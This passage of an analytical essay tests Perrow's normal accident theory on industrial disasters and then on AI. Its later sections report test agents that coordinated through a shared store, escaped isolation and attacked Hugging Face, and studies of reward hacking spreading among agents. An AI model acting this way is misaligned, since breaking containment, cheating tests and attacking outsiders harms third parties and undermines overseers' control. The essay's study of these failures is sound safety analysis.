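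At least one event fits Perrow's prediction. In 1985 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant lost the water supply to its steam generators, and EHS Today reports that the incident was rated at the time as the second worst after Three Mile Island. But Perrow did not define a near accident, so nobody can say whether there were six or sixteen. He also did little more than extend the past rate into the future, which requires no theory.

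In 1984 Perrow expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years, and Chernobyl happened two years later. But by his own account Chernobyl was not a normal accident, so it doesn't support his theory.

The year 2000 began without the worldwide normal accident that some people had feared. Many computers stored years as two digits and might have failed when 1999 ended. Perrow mostly credits the repairs made beforehand. But there were still many failures, including some in cash machines and power plants, and they did not combine. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

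The nuclear forecasts are hard to judge because the record is so short. After Fukushima, General Electric defended the design of the reactors there by pointing to its 40 years of successful operation. Perrow, citing the sociologist John Downer, replied that the world has too few reactors, of too many designs, for such figures to mean anything. A standard calculation supports him. To be 95 percent confident that a reactor's yearly risk of an accident is below 1 in 10,000, an analyst would need about 30,000 reactor-years without one. But the shortage of data is a problem for Perrow too, since nobody can use it to show that the risk can't be reduced below some level.

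A gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people in 1984. Hundreds of plants that could have had a disaster of that size had existed for decades, yet only Bhopal had one. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the US government counted 17 releases at American plants in 20 years that could have been as bad as Bhopal's.

Perrow argues that a catastrophe needs many conditions to coincide: a large amount of poison or explosive, the right wind or a spark, and people living nearby who have had no warning. The explosion that wrecked the Flixborough chemical works in England in 1974 happened on a Saturday, so few staff were at work and most of the townspeople were away shopping. As a rough illustration, if a disaster needs four independent conditions and each is present half the time, only one release in 16 becomes a disaster. At those odds, there is about a one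 in three chance that 17 releases would all pass without a disaster.

A long period without a catastrophe is weak evidence that plants are safe. The theory is also hard to refute, because Perrow can explain both the disasters and their absence.

### Measuring complexity and coupling

A better test would compare the number of smaller accidents, which are common, at plants that differ in complexity and coupling. Researchers would need a way to measure complexity and coupling before any accident happens. Hopkins complains that the theory's concepts are ill-defined, and *organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, lists the objection that they are too vague to test.

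Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems by their accidents, and even scholars who accept his theory disagree about particular cases. One case in his book is the DC-10 airliner, whose cargo doors blew open in flight more than once. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, argues that these were component failure accidents because a single faulty latch caused them.

A gas blowout at Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform, shows why it is hard to classify a system in advance. The people who planned the work on the well did not think it especially complex. Once they had lost control of the well, the crew had to guess from vague signs what was happening below. They needed heavy drilling mud to stop the gas, but a ship delivering the mud might have ignited the gas. They had also shut down the main power supply, which they needed to pump the mud, because of the risk of ignition. SINTEF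 concludes that a system can become much more complex during an accident. That is plausible, but if complexity appears only once things go wrong, nobody can use it to predict which systems will fail.

Frederick Wolf made the most serious attempt to test the theory. His *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that very few tests had been done since 1984. Sammarco describes Wolf's method in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*. Wolf treated a refinery as a set of process units, the pipes that link them, and the points where the pipes meet and staff monitor flow, pressure and temperature. He used these to calculate an index of complexity, the largest number of different states the refinery could be in. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous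 material, and more fires and explosions.

In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a link between a refinery's resources and its accidental releases. The result was significant at p = 0.01, so chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about one time in a hundred. Wolf suggests that tight coupling may come from managers' budgets as well as from the process itself.

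Perrow welcomed Wolf's work as support, and it shows that researchers can test part of the theory. But a refinery with more units and pipes also has more places to leak, even if no two failures interact, so a higher number of releases is not enough to show that interactions caused them. A difference between refineries also doesn't show that the safest ones can't become safer. If budgets help determine coupling, managers can loosen it by spending more, which is closer to Hopkins's view than to Perrow's.

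Wolf's index also works only for refineries. Sammarco, an engineer at a US government institute for workplace safety, tried to find measures for computer systems. He had 32 people operate a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting control system. They found the complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Five of his 15 measures of the system's structure matched their ratings. However, the experiment measured confusion rather than accidents.

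### Accidents from reasonable mistakes

Downer gives a different reason for thinking that some accidents are unavoidable. Engineers must rely on beliefs about how materials and machines behave, and a belief can be well founded and still be false. He calls an accident caused by such a belief an epistemic accident, and it can happen in a system that is neither complex nor tightly coupled.

His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988 an eighteen-foot section of the cabin skin tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet above Hawaii. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had divided the skin into small panels with straps between them, so that a tear would open one panel and stop. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Engineers knew that metal fatigue caused tiny cracks around the rivets, but believed inspectors would find any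 crack long before it grew to that length. On Flight 243, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one.

Boeing had tested half a fuselage for fatigue by pressurising and depressurising it 150,000 times, the equivalent of twice the plane's intended life, and found no major cracks. But the test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued, whereas the Aloha plane was 19 years old, flew in salty air and had faults in its glue that had let water seep between the sheets of metal. Boeing could not have tested every combination of age, climate and manufacturing fault.

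Even here, people disagree about whether the accident was avoidable. The official investigators called the airline's maintenance deficient, while the airline said it had followed all the rules.

Downer argues that epistemic accidents, unlike normal accidents, are likely to happen again, because every machine built on the same false belief has the same flaw, and that engineers learn from them. He thinks ten thousand identical reactors could run for a thousand years without repeating Three Mile Island. This is hard to accept, since Davis-Besse had already gone through much of the same sequence. At both plants, the crew cut back the water because they believed a full pressurizer meant a full core. That belief about how the reactor behaved was false, so Three Mile Island was at least partly an epistemic accident.

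Downer's argument partly supports the strong sense of "inevitable", because no amount of care can reveal every false belief in advance. But the risk falls as engineers correct their beliefs, so it need not have a permanent lower limit unless they keep introducing new designs and materials. Airlines changed their inspections after the Aloha accident, and Downer reports that no similar accident had followed by 2010. He attributes the safety of modern aircraft partly to hundreds of earlier crashes and to manufacturers' reluctance to change designs that work. The nuclear industry has far fewer machines to learn from, and each serious accident can contaminate a large area.

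## Whether the theory applies to AI

In 2018, when most AI systems did one narrow job, Maas argued in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that many of them already met Perrow's conditions. Nobody could fully explain why a neural network, a program that learns from examples, produced a particular output. Some systems, such as those that trade shares, acted too fast for a person to step in. Competing companies and armies also had reasons to release systems early and keep quiet about faults.

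Maas repeated Perrow's warning that a safeguard such as an automatic monitor is one more part that can fail unnoticed, and that people may trust it too much. In the 2003 Gulf War, Patriot air defences shot down friendly aircraft, partly because operators approved the system's requests out of habit. Maas made an exception for slow uses of AI. A court that consults software about sentencing has time to catch errors, at least in principle.

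Much of this argument treats opacity as if it were interactive complexity. If a model misreads a scan and nobody can say why, only one part has failed, whereas a system accident needs two or more failures that combine. Maas's case is therefore stronger for trading programs that react to one another than for a model working alone.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed the AI systems of the time on Perrow's chart as complex but loosely coupled, because few of them fed one model's output into another. They expected this to become more common, for example in a self-driving car that takes spoken instructions through a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They suggested adding a screen where the user confirms each operation, which would loosen the coupling somewhat.

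They also added two dimensions to Perrow's. Availability means that almost anyone can obtain and run a model, so accidents can start in many more places. Incompleteness means that a model has limited accuracy and may do badly in unfamiliar conditions. Both are good reasons to expect more accidents, but neither makes those accidents normal in Perrow's sense. He argued that some systems would fail even with reliable parts, and a model that is wrong one time in five is an unreliable part.

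Companies now run teams of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. The agents share files, send messages and build on each other's work. This has tightened the coupling between them, so the earlier description of AI systems as loosely coupled is out of date. A team that writes software can usually stop without harm, but one that controls a power grid might not be able to.

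### Inevitable accidents and reliable organisations

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) draws on both Perrow and his opponents. It cites Perrow for the claim that accidents in complex systems are inevitable, and concludes that AI companies should focus on keeping accidents from becoming catastrophes. It also argues that a strong safety culture makes catastrophes less likely, and points to the organisations that run aircraft carriers, reactors and air traffic control.

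Their summary of Perrow mentions complexity but leaves out tight coupling. Without it, the argument would apply equally to universities, which Perrow classed as complex but did not consider dangerous. Their advice does reflect the idea, though, since they recommend releasing a model to a few users first, which gives a company time to correct mistakes before they spread.

Hendrycks and colleagues use examples that fit the argument badly. They cite Challenger and Chernobyl to show that accidents happen even with great expertise and little outside competition, but Perrow had excluded both because people made large, avoidable mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the disasters in much the same way, blaming "errors in judgment and insufficient safety precautions" for Challenger and a badly prepared night shift for Chernobyl. These disasters support their case for safety culture. Their AI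 example is not a system accident either, because a single mistake caused it. Researchers at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward they were using to train a model, which then produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight.

Accidents can be inevitable even if catastrophes are not, and Perrow also separated the two. He wanted to prevent catastrophes by redesigning or abandoning the technology, while Hendrycks and colleagues rely more on culture, though they admit that high reliability practices are "not a panacea".

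Hendrycks and colleagues stress that even the people who build AI do not understand its inner workings. This matters more than they suggest, because La Porte and Consolini reported that people in highly reliable organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, know nearly everything about the technical side of their work. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, AI companies lack one of the things that may have made those organisations safe.

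### Dangers that people already knew about

Other writers look for the danger in how AI companies behave. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) takes its main idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. She uses "normalization of deviance" to describe how an organisation gradually comes to accept departures from its own safety standards because nothing has yet gone wrong. Vaughan developed the idea from the Challenger disaster. Engineers had recorded damage to the O-rings on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable.

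Barkett and colleagues see the same process in AI companies. Competition makes safety tests look like delays, and each model released without a disaster makes the next release easier to approve. Safety researchers' findings may not reach the people who decide on releases. The companies also design and run most of the tests that are supposed to restrain them.

They call their reading of Three Mile Island complementary to Perrow's, but it leads to different remedies. They want safety staff who can stop a release without the consent of managers facing a deadline, and outside investigators like those who examine air crashes. Perrow would expect some accidents even with these measures. The paper's evidence cannot settle this, because it comes from three famous disasters. They concede that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure.

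Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, disagree with Perrow more directly. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They call it a misconception that disasters such as Three Mile Island and Bhopal came from interactions nobody could have foreseen. In their view, people knew the hazards and did not act. They prefer the system safety approach, and argue that we can learn little about a whole system from one component's high test score.

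One of their examples is a program that American health-care providers used to find patients who needed extra care. It used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients with the same illnesses, so the program underestimated their needs, although nothing in it had broken. Kroll and colleagues also cite Perrow for the idea that failure is a normal possibility in a system, which designers would probably have removed if they had foreseen it. That idea is hard to reconcile with the claim that people knew the hazards all along.

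Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use "normal" in a different sense from Perrow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, rather than as something like a separate, superintelligent species. A technology can be normal in this sense whether or not it is prone to normal accidents.

Kapoor and Narayanan applied their view to recent escapes by AI agents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They treat the escapes mainly as security failures, and put more hope in restricting what agents can do than in training them to behave well. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, which is what Barkett and colleagues would have predicted.

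### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but they all installed software through one shared store. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

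Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents had worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

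The incident has clear signs of interactive complexity. The shared store is what Perrow called a common-mode connection, a part that serves several others. Nobody built it for conversation, just as nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engines of the Dauntless Colocotronis. The store became dangerous when combined with impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and the effects of training. OpenAI had taught some agents to work in teams, and thinks the habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. Its training had also sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their tools' limits.

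Tight coupling is harder to find. An agent left the first message in the store on 12 May, and the attack on Hugging Face came two months later. For most of that time, OpenAI's staff had time to act but did not understand what was happening. They could have paused the tests at any point, whereas the crew at Three Mile Island could not stop the fuel from producing heat. Hugging Face had much less slack. The agents spread from one part of its systems to several groups of servers within about a day, and Hugging Face could not pause OpenAI's tests.

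OpenAI also knew about part of the danger. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the message board, and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had a new board.

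OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the agents' messages. If that is right, OpenAI failed to pass the information on internally, as Babcock & Wilcox had failed to do with its warning memo. METR did not check this part of OpenAI's account. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

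Perrow would have focused on the word "hindsight". Someone who knew about the message board might still not have expected an attack on another company. One of the outside investigators called the incident "absolutely wild" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But OpenAI only needed to treat agents reaching the internet as an event to prevent, which is where system safety would start. That did not require predicting the attack, and OpenAI had already seen agents reach the internet in May. Kapoor and Narayanan say that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in. The incident was therefore not a normal accident in Perrow's strict sense, which requires that everyone was trying very hard to be safe.

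Another reason the agents fit Perrow's theory badly is that they were looking for weaknesses, whereas valves fail by chance. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several layers of imperfect safeguards, so that each covers the gaps in the others. Kroll and colleagues object that this model assumes failures are random.

The objection matters because barriers that stop nearly all random faults may not stop agents that share what works. Suppose a system has four barriers and a random fault gets past each one time in ten, so it gets past all four one time in 10,000. If agents tackle the barriers in order, with the same one-in-ten chance on each attempt, and share whatever works, they need an average of ten attempts per barrier, or 40 in all. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone.

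Agents may find dangerous combinations that designers missed, which strengthens Perrow's premise that designers cannot foresee them all. But it also makes the problem look more like an attack than an accident, and security engineers already assume that someone is searching for the gaps. Perrow's theory could still cover the agents if the model is treated as a flawed part. A single model drove most of the attack, so many agents probably shared its flaws, which would make this a common-mode failure.

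It is less clear what the flaw was. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) argues that such agents cannot step back and question a plan when events show that it makes no sense. Yet some of them noticed that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. One agent paused because it recognised it had no permission to run code there. Another then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, creating time pressure that nothing in the test required.

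### Experiments on groups of agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how cheating spreads among AI agents. The study gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could report the fault or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had passed.

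Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

This is loose coupling, because a neighbour's cheat made cheating more likely without forcing it. When honest agents posted warnings, 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without them. No agent in the networks cheated on a second problem, but cheating did carry over to new problems in a smaller experiment where agents had seen a cheat accepted.

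The results are a bigger problem for redundancy. Two agents that each cheat 7 percent of the time, independently, will both cheat about one time in 200. But if the second agent cheats 94 percent of the time after seeing the first one's cheat accepted, both will cheat about one time in 15.

Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only one of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could see how they were done, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them also cheated. Keeping rejected work out of the record might help more than adding a second reviewer, since it would remove a connection from the system instead of adding a part.

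Maas recommended using a variety of AI designs so that one error would not spread to all of them. Vaid's results give this some support, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. But each of his networks used a single model, so he did not test whether a mixture would stop the spread. He also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

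*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. On another task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding false ones, teams running the same model did only 3 points worse on safety.

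The researchers blame much of the difference on diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own assignments and were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice harm or try to fix it. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the average gap between teams and single agents. The link was weaker on the news task. An AI model identified the behaviours from transcripts. It had to quote evidence, but the researchers had told it how each run ended, so its judgements may suffer from the hindsight that Perrow complained about.

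These agents resemble the inspectors who relax because someone else is checking. Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with the power to change any part of it.

That result favours Perrow's opponents. He doubted that an organisation could combine central authority with close knowledge of the work, but in these small teams one agent could have both. The result is weaker evidence about accidents that nobody foresees, because the instructions stated from the start that a missed case of sepsis would be fatal.
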